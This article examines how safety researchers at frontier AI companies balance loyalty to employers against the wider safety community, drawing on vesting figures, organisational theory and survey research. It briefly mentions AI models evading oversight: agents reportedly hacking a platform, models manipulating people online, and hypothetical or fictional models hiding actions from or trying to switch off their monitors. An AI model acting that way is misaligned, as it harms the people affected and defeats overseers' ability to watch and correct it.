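# Divided loyalties of safety researchers employed by frontier AI companies

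## Safety researchers and the groups they answer to

Safety researchers at frontier AI companies work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the AI models their employers build. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their safety researchers also belong to a wider community of scientists, non-profits, government institutes and funders that formed around concern about AI. Researchers can usually meet their obligations to both groups with the same conduct, but those obligations conflict when the employer wants silence or speed and the community expects a warning.

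### What safety researchers do

Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intended, even when nobody is checking. In one well-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and try to work out what they represent. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it could help somebody break into a computer network or whether it behaves worse when it seems to be unobserved. Safeguards teams build filters, monitors and access limits against misuse, and then try to get round them.

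Incident investigators use logs to reconstruct how a model came to do something it should not have. They have had serious cases to work on, including two that Benton (2026) mentions in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*: hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Some safety staff do no experiments. David Robinson, for example, led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

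Much safety research needs unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and internal logs that only the employer has. This is a large part of why someone who fears the technology might work for a company that builds it. The results also serve the company. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models easier to control and much more useful to customers, so people in the field still argue about how much such work reduces risk and how much it speeds up the race between AI companies.

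Safety teams do not always have a separate chain of command. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Under that arrangement, a safety researcher who wants to delay a model raises the objection with an executive who is also responsible for building it.

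### The safety community

The AI safety community is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, including safety teams inside companies. These numbers are rough, because they rest on the author's intuitive guesses for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the dataset had 30. Another noted that the author kept revising past figures upward, and inferred that the true current count might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. Even doubling the estimate gives only about 1,200 technical staff in 2025, while Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

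In a field this small, people train together and then go to work for different organisations. MATS, a 12-week research programme with offices in Berkeley and London, says in an advertisement for new applicants that more than 200 of its alumni work at a group of organisations that includes the companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), and the non-profits METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. A researcher at a company may therefore have shared an office with the person who now tests that company's models.

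A safety researcher can move quickly from an AI company to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests companies' models or investigates their incidents. Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team under Evan Hubinger, left in late August 2026, and announced two weeks later that he would join METR, one such evaluator. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). People also move between rival companies, and several former OpenAI employees had gone to Anthropic by July 2026, according to Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026).

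The AI safety community has no membership list and no agreed position on the AI companies. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked, among other things, what mistakes the community had made. Some said it had fed a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them. Others said its advocacy of a pause in AI development was unhelpful. The sample was small and not representative, and the interviews are now old. They still show that members can have opposite ideas of what the community expects, since one may regard a job at OpenAI as useful service while another regards it as part of the problem.

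### What each side expects

A safety researcher's obligations to the employer are easier to write down than those to other groups. The researcher has to do the assigned work, protect confidential information, and follow security rules about who may see a model, its code and its test results. American common law also imposes a general duty of loyalty, under which an employee must act for the employer's benefit in matters connected with the job, must not compete with the employer while working there, and must not use or share its confidential information for other purposes. English law has a similar implied duty of fidelity. Neither duty requires an employee to agree with the employer, and statutes protect some disclosures that the duty would otherwise forbid. Some contracts also include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise the company.

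Confidentiality can serve safety as well as commercial interests. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help people exploit them. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), the company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

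The safety community expects researchers to be candid about how dangerous they think the models are, to publish methods and results so that others can check and use them (including results that embarrass the employer), and to warn people outside the company when something is going wrong. These expectations come from science and the purpose of the field, and no contract sets them out. The companies once shared much of this outlook. Curi points out that many of them began as research labs that prized openness and collaboration, so a researcher who expects to publish may only be expecting the company to act as it used to.

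Benton argues that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If he is right, a few hundred employees may be the only people able to raise the alarm. He nonetheless addresses his demands to companies and does not ask former colleagues to leak. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report incidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessment.

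An employer can enforce these obligations by dismissing or suing a researcher, while the community can only think less of them. The field is so small, though, that a poor reputation affects who will collaborate with a researcher and who will hire them next.

Suppose an evaluator finds, a week before release, that a new model can hide its actions from the software that monitors it. Her manager wants to keep the finding inside the company until the team has a fix. Her friends at other organisations would want to know now, since their models may have the same flaw. Organisational theorists call this role conflict, and it can arise without anyone acting in bad faith.

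### Shares and vesting

Pay gives safety researchers a personal stake in their conclusions. Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which vest, or become fully the employee's, over time. American start-ups usually spread vesting over four years with a one-year "cliff", so nothing vests during the first year and a quarter of the package vests at the end of it, as Walker explained in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025).

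A researcher granted 4,800 shares on that schedule, with monthly vesting after the cliff, gets nothing if she leaves after 11 months. Without the cliff, she would keep 1,100 shares. She owns 1,200 shares after 12 months, and each further month adds 100. If she leaves after 30 months, she keeps 3,000 and gives up the other 1,800.

OpenAI cut its own vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025) reports that the company wanted to let new employees take risks without fear of dismissal before their first shares arrived. Objecting to a manager's plan is one such risk, though nothing suggests OpenAI had safety objections in mind, and Walker read the change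 as a move in the competition for engineers. The change helps a dissenter only in the first year, after which leaving costs as much as it did before.

Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026 put figures on the stake. Its staff held two kinds of award: about 1.77 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price (on average $2.91), and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of a share once the holder has worked long enough. At the offering price of $83 the two pools came to $232.5 billion, as EconoTimes calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Divided by 5,300 employees, that gives the figure of roughly $44 million a head in Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*

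That average ignores taxes and the cost of buying the option shares. It also isn't typical, because early employees hold far more than late ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites a model-based estimate that put up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 above $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, puts at least 400 above $100 million. The prospectus gives only totals, so it doesn't show what safety researchers hold.

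The restricted stock units matter most for loyalty. None of those in the count had met its service condition on the day of the debut. At $83 they were worth about $85 billion, which staff could collect only by staying. Vested shares tie people less tightly, because the owner can resign and keep them, but a warning that frightens investors still costs her money. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 earnings, so over half remained exposed to the share price for longer. An evaluator or government institute that hires from a company therefore has to ask whether the recruit still owns shares in that company.

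Wealth can also make researchers less dependent on their employer, since someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. Curi reports that the best researchers are so scarce that they have great leverage over their employers while they stay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from the safety mission (Kanchwala, *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, 2026). The totals don't show which of these effects is strongest.

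### A shared mission

Many safety researchers joined their employers because they believed in the company's stated purpose, so their attachment is not only financial. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A safety researcher could adopt that purpose unchanged as their own. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance the purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people its conduct affects.

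The two loyalties often call for the same action. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw and gets it fixed before release serves the company, the community and her own conscience. Benton describes former colleagues who want to do right by the world and are terrified by the systems they build. Hubinger, his old manager, has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, and had worked on the problem for years before there was money in it. But many safety staff Benton knows also feel trapped, because they may be taking part in enormous harm if their company carries on, while less conscientious people will take its place if it stops. Benton had just resigned and was writing about people he knows, so his account is good evidence that the feeling exists but doesn't establish how common it is.

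A shared mission can make dissent easier, because an objector can appeal to the company's stated purpose, but it can also make dissent harder if staff come to assume that whatever helps the company win helps humanity. Sharing the mission does not give employees control over it. Anthropic created a class of shares for employees that carries votes only on limited matters. An entity owned by the co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder business, and a trust of financially disinterested outsiders chooses most of the board. An employee who thinks the company has strayed from its mission therefore has to either persuade someone or leave.

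### Voice, exit and whistleblowing

Voice means trying to change an organisation by objecting, either internally or in public. A nurse who tells the ward manager that the night shift has too few staff is using voice. Exit means leaving, with or without an explanation, as when a cook quits a restaurant because the kitchen is dirty. Whistleblowing means that a present or former member discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. A mechanic does this when he tells the transport regulator that his garage signs off brakes nobody has tested.

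Some people combine exit and voice. Robinson left OpenAI and then argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Others speak up and stay. According to Curi, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI employees say they helped move the company towards supporting regulation. A company spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that OpenAI's positions come from what it sees in its own technology.

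What a researcher says matters as much as where she says it. A researcher who doubts that a new model is ready can post on X that AI companies are releasing models too quickly. This is a public opinion that reveals none of the company's confidential information, and frontier companies have been fairly relaxed about such posts. She can also write to the head of research that the tests were too short and the release should wait. This internal objection may contain a lot of confidential detail, but everyone who reads it is entitled to see it. If she instead sends the unpublished test results to a journalist or a regulator, she is disclosing confidential facts.

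Opinion, disclosure and whistleblowing sometimes overlap. "I have seen the results and I would not release this model" sounds like an opinion, but it also tells outsiders something about the results. Leaking a launch date discloses confidential information but is not whistleblowing, because it reveals no danger. An employee who reports falsified safety tests to the company's own board is a whistleblower, even though no information leaves the company.

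## How organisational theory explains conflicting roles

A researcher may be unable to tell whether a sentence counts as an opinion or a disclosure. From the 1950s onwards, organisational theorists studied similar problems among industrial scientists, college teachers, nurses and purchasing managers. They asked why capable people so often felt that they could not do their jobs without letting somebody down, and looked for the answer mostly in the jobs rather than in the people's characters.

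### Role senders and role conflict

In *Organizational Stress*, Kahn and colleagues (1964) described a job as a set of expectations held by other people, whom they called role senders. A ward nurse's role senders include the head nurse, the doctors, the patients and the nurses on the next shift. Each tells her what they think she ought to do, or signals it through a complaint, a favour or silence. She understands these messages more or less as the senders meant them and acts on them. The senders then press harder or ease off, depending on what they see her do.

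A role sender does not need any authority. A former colleague who now works for a third-party evaluator cannot give a safety researcher orders, but if she cares what he thinks of her, his expectations also put pressure on her.

Role conflict arises when meeting one expectation makes it harder to meet another. Kahn and colleagues distinguished four sources of it:

- Within one sender: a manager asks for a more thorough test of a model and wants the results two days sooner.
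- Between senders: the security team wants test logs to stay on the company's computers, and an outside evaluator wants copies.
- Between roles: a researcher reviews grant applications for a safety non-profit in the evenings, and an applicant proposes a method that her employer is secretly developing.
- Between person and role: a researcher has to help prepare a model for release and believes that nobody should release it.

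Knowing the source of a role conflict helps because the remedies differ. A manager can move a deadline, and two departments can negotiate. A grant reviewer whose roles conflict can step down or pass the application to someone else. But a better schedule or clearer instructions will not help a researcher who thinks the whole release is wrong.

QIC-WD's *Role Stress* distinguishes role conflict, which comes from too much contradictory information, from role ambiguity, which comes from too little information. It defines ambiguity as uncertainty about one's responsibilities, the behaviour others expect and the standard for success. A flat ban on speaking to journalists is clear, though it may conflict with a researcher's conscience. An instruction to "use good judgement about what you share" may not conflict with anything, but it may still leave her unsure what she can share.

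Companies have some reason to leave publication rules loose. Safety research produces findings that nobody foresaw, and a rule strict enough to cover all of them would also stop researchers from publishing much harmless work. *Role Ambiguity*, a review of the research, considers whether some ambiguity motivates people and only larger amounts harm them. But under loose rules, the researcher bears much of the risk if her judgement differs from her employer's. *A Path-Analytic Study of the Consequences of Role Conflict and Ambiguity* (Bedeian and Armenakis, 1981) links both role conflict and role ambiguity to tension, job dissatisfaction, lower commitment and a greater inclination to leave.

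### Cosmopolitans and locals

Kahn's scheme treats a person mainly as the target of other people's demands. In two earlier articles, published in 1957 and 1958, the sociologist Alvin Gouldner asked which of those people a professional most wants to please. He studied teachers at a small American college and called some of them cosmopolitans. They had little loyalty to the college, were strongly committed to their specialised skills, and cared most about the judgement of people outside the college. An economist who would readily leave for a better department is one example. Gouldner called teachers with the opposite pattern locals.

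Gouldner thought organisations needed both "cosmopolitans", who identify with their profession, and "locals", who identify with their employer, because organisations need expertise and loyalty and often find them in different people. The idea seems to suit AI companies well. A manager could easily sort a safety team into people who talk about "the field" and people who talk about "the company", and use that to decide whom to trust with secrets.

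Commitment to a profession and loyalty to an employer probably aren't opposite ends of one scale. Glaser (1963) reanalysed questionnaires from 1952 that covered all 332 resident researchers at a government medical research organisation. He classed 186 of them as highly motivated because they gave the utmost importance both to freedom in their work and to contributing to basic knowledge. On Gouldner's account, these researchers should have neglected the organisation. They did spend more time on their own research, and the share who spent at least 21 hours a week on it was 15 percentage points higher than among their colleagues. But they worked longer weeks overall and did not take the time from their other duties. They were also less inclined than their colleagues to delegate tasks, took more interest in outside contacts, and had a stronger sense of belonging to the organisation.

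Glaser's explanation was that the organisation existed to do basic research, so what was good for a scientist's reputation was also good for the employer. Earlier writers had studied industrial laboratories, where the two interests differed. In one summary he cites, the scientist's motto was "How much do we know about this?" and the businessman's was "What is the value of this to the company?" Glaser called his measures crude and said he was suggesting a theory, not testing one. Even so, his result is some evidence against treating every outside tie as a loss of loyalty. Later researchers have measured attachment to the employer and to the profession separately, so a person can be high on both, low on both or high on only one.

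He also guessed that if his organisation turned to applied work, some of the most motivated scientists would become plain cosmopolitans, and others would lose a little of their scientific ambition and adapt. This forecast is uncomfortable for companies that began as open research labs and now sell products, because a safety researcher's two loyalties could go from compatible to conflicting even if her own views stayed the same.

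The comparison is limited because some people in the safety community want AI companies to shut down, or at least slow down. Glaser's scientists wanted knowledge and recognition from their profession, and an industrial chemist who publishes a paper is not usually arguing that the factory should close.

### Boundary spanners

Some safety researchers deal with people outside the company as part of their job. They negotiate access for evaluators, speak at conferences or answer questions from government institutes. Organisational theorists call people in such positions boundary spanners, a term that also covers salespeople, buyers and lobbyists.

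Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker (1977) gave boundary spanners, the people who link an organisation to outsiders, two functions: information processing and external representation. A researcher processes information when she comes back from a conference and tells her team which two of the forty talks matter and why. Her colleagues don't have to read everything, but they now depend on her selection and can't easily check it. She represents the company when she presents it to outsiders, obtains things it needs from them and helps to maintain its reputation. The two functions can conflict, because outsiders tell more to a person who is frank with them, but a representative who is frank about her employer's failures may not be doing the job her employer intended.

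Outside contacts are also of little use without inside ones. Michael Tushman and Thomas Scanlan (1981) pointed out that to bring information into an organisation, somebody has to obtain it and then get colleagues to use it. Groups develop their own vocabulary and assumptions, so a boundary spanner needs enough standing in both groups to understand what people mean and get them to listen. An outside evaluator will not describe a worrying result candidly to someone he regards as a company spokesman, and the engineers who could act on it will not change their plans for someone they regard as an activist. A company that wants to benefit from its researchers' outside ties therefore has a selfish reason to let them keep their credibility with outsiders.

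An organisation also has reason to be suspicious of its boundary spanners, the employees who deal with outsiders on its behalf. J. Stacy Adams explained in a 1976 handbook chapter that a boundary spanner spends time away from colleagues, gets to know outsiders well and hears their case at length. Her colleagues see little of these conversations. They may wonder whose interests she is representing, so they watch her. They have some grounds for concern, because she has the means to leak information and, in AI safety, might well apply for a job with the outsiders she deals with.

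Adams was interested in how monitoring affects a representative. A representative who knows her own side is monitoring her tries to look loyal, so she takes a harder line and shares less than her instructions allow. Outsiders find her less helpful and the negotiations go worse, which gives her colleagues another reason to doubt her. Monitoring also makes her good behaviour weaker evidence of loyalty, because her manager still doesn't know how she behaves when she isn't closely watched.

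Later writers describe the same double task in other settings. Druckman, in *Boundary role conflict*, describes a negotiator as having to watch the other side for changes in its position and her own side for what it wants. Kroeger and Bachmann, in *Trusting Across Boundaries*, used British book publishing to study how trust between two individuals becomes trust between their organisations, and the problems that arise when a boundary spanner's own organisation is suspicious of the partner. Perrone, Zaheer and McEvily (2003), in *Free to Be Trusted?*, argue that suppliers trust a purchasing manager more when she is free to make and keep commitments. Tight control of boundary spanners can therefore reduce outsiders' trust, even when the company has good reasons for that control.

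### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines when a dissatisfied member objects and when she leaves, a question that role theorists mostly left open. Hirschman, an economist, noticed that economists thought mainly about exit (customers buy elsewhere) and political scientists mainly about voice (citizens complain). Either can alert an organisation to a problem. But exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would have been the most effective critics, are often the first to leave.

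Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant a special attachment to an organisation, makes exit less likely. Suppose a researcher values her present job at 60 points, a reformed version of it at 100 and a job elsewhere at 70. She thinks objecting has a 20 per cent chance of producing the reform. Staying to object is then worth 68 points (0.8 × 60 plus 0.2 × 100), less than the job elsewhere, so she leaves. If attachment to the company adds five points to staying, the total is 73 and she stays to argue. Hirschman's original account generally treated the time and effort that voice takes as a drawback. In a later essay of the same name, he allowed that they can become a benefit. A researcher who finds speaking up for her beliefs worthwhile in itself might stay for that reason alone.

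A safety researcher who stays has time to be heard, and if she is loyal she has more reason to speak up. Yet Hirschman thought that voice works best when the person could also leave. Managers have little need to listen to somebody who would never quit. A threat to resign carries particular weight when the person making it plainly doesn't want to go.

He also recognised that loyalty could keep people quiet. Members who sacrificed a lot to join an organisation may be slow to admit that it is getting worse. He discussed officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration, where colleagues accepted them as the regular dissenters. Everybody could predict their objections and discount them, while these officials could tell themselves that they were preventing something worse. A safety researcher whose objections are always recorded in the minutes but never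 change a release date could be in a similar position.

When an organisation's products affect everyone, exit does not let a person escape them. A researcher who resigns from an AI company still lives in a world with its models, and so do the people she worries about. Hirschman saw that such a person may go on caring about the organisation's output after leaving, which gives her a reason to stay and fight, or to leave and criticise in public.

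Unvested shares complicate Hirschman's account of exit, voice and loyalty, because they delay researchers' departure even when they feel no attachment to the company, and can also discourage them from raising concerns. A manager who sees only that a researcher has stayed could easily take this for loyalty.

### Tempered radicals

Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, applied the term "tempered radicals" to people who neither leave their organisation nor settle down in it. These people identify with the organisation but are also committed to a cause or community that may be at odds with its dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully drew on interviews, archival reports and their own experience of feeling they were in this position. Glessmer (2025), in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995) on “Tempered radicalism”*, explains that "tempered"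 here means moderate, hardened like steel, and having a temper.

Such people seem too radical to some associates and too conservative to others. Either group may conclude that one identity is real and the other an act, and accuse them of hypocrisy. Meyerson and Scully reject this reading because both commitments can be sincere. The position is still tiring, and CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism* (2026) describes two common ways to end the discomfort, leaving and assimilating. It is hard for people to notice their own assimilation. They may work for years to gain an insider's influence, then find they are less willing to use it.

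The usual tactic is to look for small wins, which let employees test at little risk to themselves how much change an organisation will tolerate. Meyerson (2004), in *The Tempered Radicals*, gives the example of Barbara Waugh, a manager at the computer company Hewlett-Packard who was planning a conference on environmental sustainability when the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Some of her speakers came from important customers, so she removed the word "conference" from the materials, called the event a customer visit and told staff that anyone could come. In September 1998, 150 people attended. By the time Meyerson wrote, about 500 employees belonged to a sustainability network inside the company.

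Meyerson presents this as a success, and it was one, though an executive who had just banned conferences might have called it evasion. The difference matters a great deal when a model's test data is involved. Waugh risked some travel money and perhaps her job, but a safety researcher who gave a forbidden data transfer a more acceptable name could expose a weakness that others would exploit, and would make it harder for later researchers to get permission for anything.

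It is also hard to tell from Meyerson's research how often the method works. She interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 others who described themselves as agents of change, after she and Scully had conducted 30 earlier interviews. People who tried small wins and gave up, or lost their jobs, may be less likely to describe themselves that way. Small wins are also slow. Six months of work on evaluation procedures is of limited use to a researcher who expects a dangerous release next week. Glessmer adds that people who take whatever opportunity comes up can lose sight of the larger problem. Meyerson herself recommends collective action for large and specific changes.

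The term "tempered radical" also doesn't fit every safety researcher, since many share their company's stated mission. They are tempered radicals only if the company's working culture has moved away from that mission, or if they want something the mission doesn't include, such as a halt to training.

### A request for data

Suppose Ines, a safety researcher, is her company's contact for an outside evaluator. The agreement between the two organisations entitles the evaluator to "test results and supporting material". On Thursday Tom, who works for the evaluator and used to share an office with Ines, asks for the full logs of a test in which a new model tried to switch off its monitor. His report is due on Monday. The logs would support the results, but they also contain passages from an internal tool that the company hasn't announced. Nobody has decided whether the agreement covers logs like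 these.

| Role sender | What the sender expects of Ines |
|---|---|
| Her manager | Keep the evaluator satisfied, and do nothing to delay the release |
| Company lawyers | Share only what the agreement covers |
| Security team | Keep internal logs on company computers |
| The tool's developers | Keep the tool secret until its launch |
| Tom | Send complete logs, because a selection could hide other failures |
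| Friends in the safety community | Make sure outsiders learn about the attempt on the monitor |

The manager's two wishes conflict if satisfying Tom takes an extra week. Tom and the security team want opposite things. Ines's role as an employee also conflicts with her role as Tom's friend and colleague in the field, and with her conscience if she believes that a report without the logs would mislead people. She also faces ambiguity, because she doesn't know what "supporting material" means or whether the company would regard a wrong guess as a mistake or as a breach of trust.

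Her safest move is to ask the lawyers and the head of safety for a written decision. That removes the ambiguity and puts the responsibility on people with the authority to take it, though the answer may come after Monday or be no. She could also suggest that Tom read the logs on a company computer, or offer to cut the passages about the tool and tell him what she cut. Either option would give him most of what he needs, but both need approval.

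If the company refuses, she can object internally and ask permission for the evaluator to state in its report that it didn't see the logs. If she resigned, Tom would have a new contact but still no logs. If she sends him the logs based on her own reading of the agreement, she may lose her job even if that reading is right. Even telling Tom "there are logs I can't give you" would give him some information. She could also do nothing until the deadline passes. That would give the lawyers, the security team and the tool's developers what they wanted, though it is tempting because it feels neutral.

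A tempered radical would probably accept the decision this time, whatever it was, and then have logs listed explicitly in the next agreement. Ines is fictional, but a dispute over work with an outside evaluator preceded OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

### Predictions that researchers could test

Adams's account implies that colleagues and outsiders will both distrust boundary spanners. A survey could compare how much colleagues and outside evaluators trust safety researchers who work with evaluators and those who rarely deal with outsiders. Companies presumably choose people they already trust for such work, which could bias the comparison, so it would be better to ask the same colleagues how much they trust someone before and after that person takes up the role.

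Strain should be greater where the rules about sharing are unclear. In *Organizational Stress and Individual Strain*, a study of heart-disease risk among administrators, engineers and scientists, Caplan (1971) also expected contact with other organisations' territory to cause strain. However, studies have not always found more role conflict among people with more outside contact. Unclear rules may do more harm than the contact itself. If so, publishing a plain list of what staff may share should reduce strain among a company's boundary spanners, even if the list is fairly strict. Researchers would have to measure ambiguity and conflict separately, since a very strict list could reduce ambiguity but increase conflict.

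If Glaser is right, loyalty to the company and loyalty to the field should go together at companies that let safety findings change their decisions, and diverge at companies where commercial goals usually win. If the two loyalties conflicted at every company, Gouldner's original account would be more plausible than its critics have allowed.

Perrone, Zaheer and McEvily's finding about buyers suggests that evaluators will trust a contact more if she can make some decisions herself. By Adams's reasoning, if a company tightens surveillance after a leak, its representatives are likely to share less, even of what they are allowed to share.

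Hirschman's model predicts that researchers who stay because they are attached to the company will object more often than those who stay mainly for unvested shares, and will be more likely to try every internal channel before they resign. If those waiting for shares object at all, they should do so noticeably more often after the vesting date.

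## Surveys of professionals committed to both an occupation and an employer

Psychologists have surveyed employees about role conflict since the 1960s, most of them with the same questionnaire. Rizzo, House and Lirtzman introduced it in *Role Conflict and Ambiguity in Complex Organizations* (1970), after testing it on two groups of managers totalling 290 people. By the early 1980s, about 85 per cent of research on role conflict and role ambiguity used it, according to Jackson and Schuler's *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (1985).

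### What the questionnaire measures

Employees read 14 statements and rate how true each is of their job. Eight describe role conflict, such as getting requests they can't reconcile, doing things that some people accept and others don't, and having to get around a rule to finish a task. The other six describe the absence of role ambiguity, such as knowing what they are responsible for and how much authority they have. Researchers reverse the scores on those six so that a high number means more ambiguity.

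Some of the conflict statements have little to do with divided loyalty. Two concern a lack of staff or resources, and one concerns unnecessary work. A safety researcher who can't get enough computing power could score high on role conflict without feeling any competing loyalty outside the company. A colleague whose manager has told her to withhold a dangerous finding might agree strongly with only two or three statements.

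Critics have argued about the questionnaire's wording for decades. Somebody who agrees with almost every statement scores high on conflict and low on ambiguity, so the two scales may look more distinct than they are. People may also adjust their answers to look good. Luthans and Rosenkrantz (1982), in *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales*, gave 540 employees of five organisations the questionnaire and a test of how much they wanted to look good. Those who cared more about looking good reported slightly less ambiguity but no less conflict, presumably because it is more embarrassing to admit that you don't know what your job is than to complain about other people's demands. The newer *Role Stressor Scales* from the Occupational Health Psychology Lab address the wording problem by reversing three of the six statements on each scale.

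One of the original statements, "I work with two or more groups that operate quite differently", is close to the situation of a safety researcher with friends at an outside evaluator. In *Beyond Role Conflict and Ambiguity*, Padmanabhanunni and Pretorius (2024) tested the questionnaire on 355 South African schoolteachers. The teachers agreed with this statement more than with any other on the conflict scale, but it fitted so poorly with the rest that Padmanabhanunni and Pretorius dropped it. For these teachers, working with different groups was common and often didn't amount to a conflict. They were volunteers from Facebook groups, so the result needs repeating elsewhere, but it is a reason not to assume that every safety researcher with outside ties feels torn.

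### Satisfaction, performance and leaving

Jackson and Schuler combined 96 articles in a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools many studies and gives larger ones more weight. These are their results for three of the outcomes:

| Outcome | Source of strain | Samples | People | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General job satisfaction | Ambiguity | 56 | 10,489 | −.30 | −.46 |
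| General job satisfaction | Conflict | 37 | 6,314 | −.31 | −.48 |
| Inclination to leave | Ambiguity | 25 | 4,974 | .18 | .29 |
| Inclination to leave | Conflict | 13 | 1,915 | .21 | .34 |
| Performance, as others rated it | Ambiguity | 17 | 3,320 | −.08 | −.12 |
| Performance, as others rated it | Conflict | 14 | 3,119 | −.07 | −.11 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means one score doesn't help predict the other. The corrected figures estimate what the correlation would be if people answered with perfect consistency and the samples covered the full range of jobs. The corrections are large and rest on assumptions, so the raw figures are a better guide to what researchers would find in an actual survey.

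If scores follow a bell curve, a raw correlation of .21 means that about 57 per cent of people with above-average role conflict are also more inclined than average to leave, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The corrected correlation of .34 raises this to about 61 per cent. A manager who used role-conflict scores to predict which researchers would resign would often be wrong, but across a company with thousands of employees, a difference of this size could mean many departures. Few studies tracked who actually left. Jackson and Schuler found three, two of which supported the idea that role strain drives people out.

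The links with performance were weaker still. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, repeated that part of the analysis with about twice as much data (74 correlations for ambiguity and 54 for conflict, compared with 37 and 24 in the earlier work). They found correlations of −.21 for ambiguity and −.07 for conflict. Not knowing what the job is seems to make people somewhat worse at it, but being torn between demands seems to have little effect on their performance. A safety researcher could therefore be in serious conflict with her employer and still run excellent evaluations, and her manager might notice nothing. But the studies measured performance by criteria such as sales, publications and supervisors' ratings. None of these would show that she had kept quiet about a dangerous result, and a supervisor might even rate her more highly for it.

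In Jackson and Schuler's analysis, written rules were associated with much less ambiguity about jobs (a corrected correlation of −.49) but only slightly less conflict (−.11). Among employees with strong professional norms, rules were associated with more conflict, because the employer's rules often contradicted those norms. A strict publication policy could have this effect on safety researchers. Jackson and Schuler recommend writing rules that agree with professional norms where such norms exist.

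Participation in decisions was correlated with less ambiguity (−.55) and less conflict (−.37). In an earlier experiment, Jackson gave some hospital nursing staff more say in decisions. The change was weakly related to ambiguity and conflict after three months, and moderately related after six. An AI company could try something similar by letting its safety researchers help write the publication policy, though it would have to wait more than a few weeks before judging the result.

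### Whether the two loyalties compete

Surveys have mostly found that people more committed to their occupation are also more committed to their employer, the opposite of what we would expect if Gouldner's cosmopolitans and locals described professionals in general. *The Dynamic Relation Between Organizational and Professional Commitment* (Chang and Choi, 2007) cites a correlation between the two commitments of .43 from a 1993 meta-analysis by Jean Wallace and .42 from a 1990 one by Mathieu and Zajac. *A meta-analytic review of occupational commitment* (Lee, Carswell and Allen, 2000) also found a positive relationship, in a review of 76 samples. A 2019 meta-analysis found a strong one, according to QIC-WD's *Occupational Commitment*.

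The relationship varies a good deal around this average. Lee and colleagues found that it depended on how compatible the profession and the employer were, much as Glaser had guessed from studying government scientists. Chang and Choi surveyed 204 researchers with doctorates at two large Korean electronics companies, who are more like AI researchers than most people in this literature. The correlation between their commitments to profession and employer was only .17, or about .22 after a correction for inconsistent answers. It was .33 among those in higher managerial posts and .12 among junior managers. A typical researcher's two loyalties did not compete, but the strength of one was a poor predictor of the strength of the other.

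"Commitment" can also mean several things. QIC-WD describes three kinds of commitment to an occupation: being proud of it, feeling obliged to stay in it, and finding it too difficult to change. Psychologists divide commitment to an employer in a similar way. A survey that did not separate the three could count a safety researcher as loyal to her company when she stayed only for her unvested shares.

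Professionals who are committed to both their occupation and their employer can still face sharp conflicts between the two over particular decisions. Similarly, a woman can be close to both her sister and her best friend and still have a problem if their weddings are on the same day. Surveys of commitment measure something like closeness and contain almost nothing about these conflicts.

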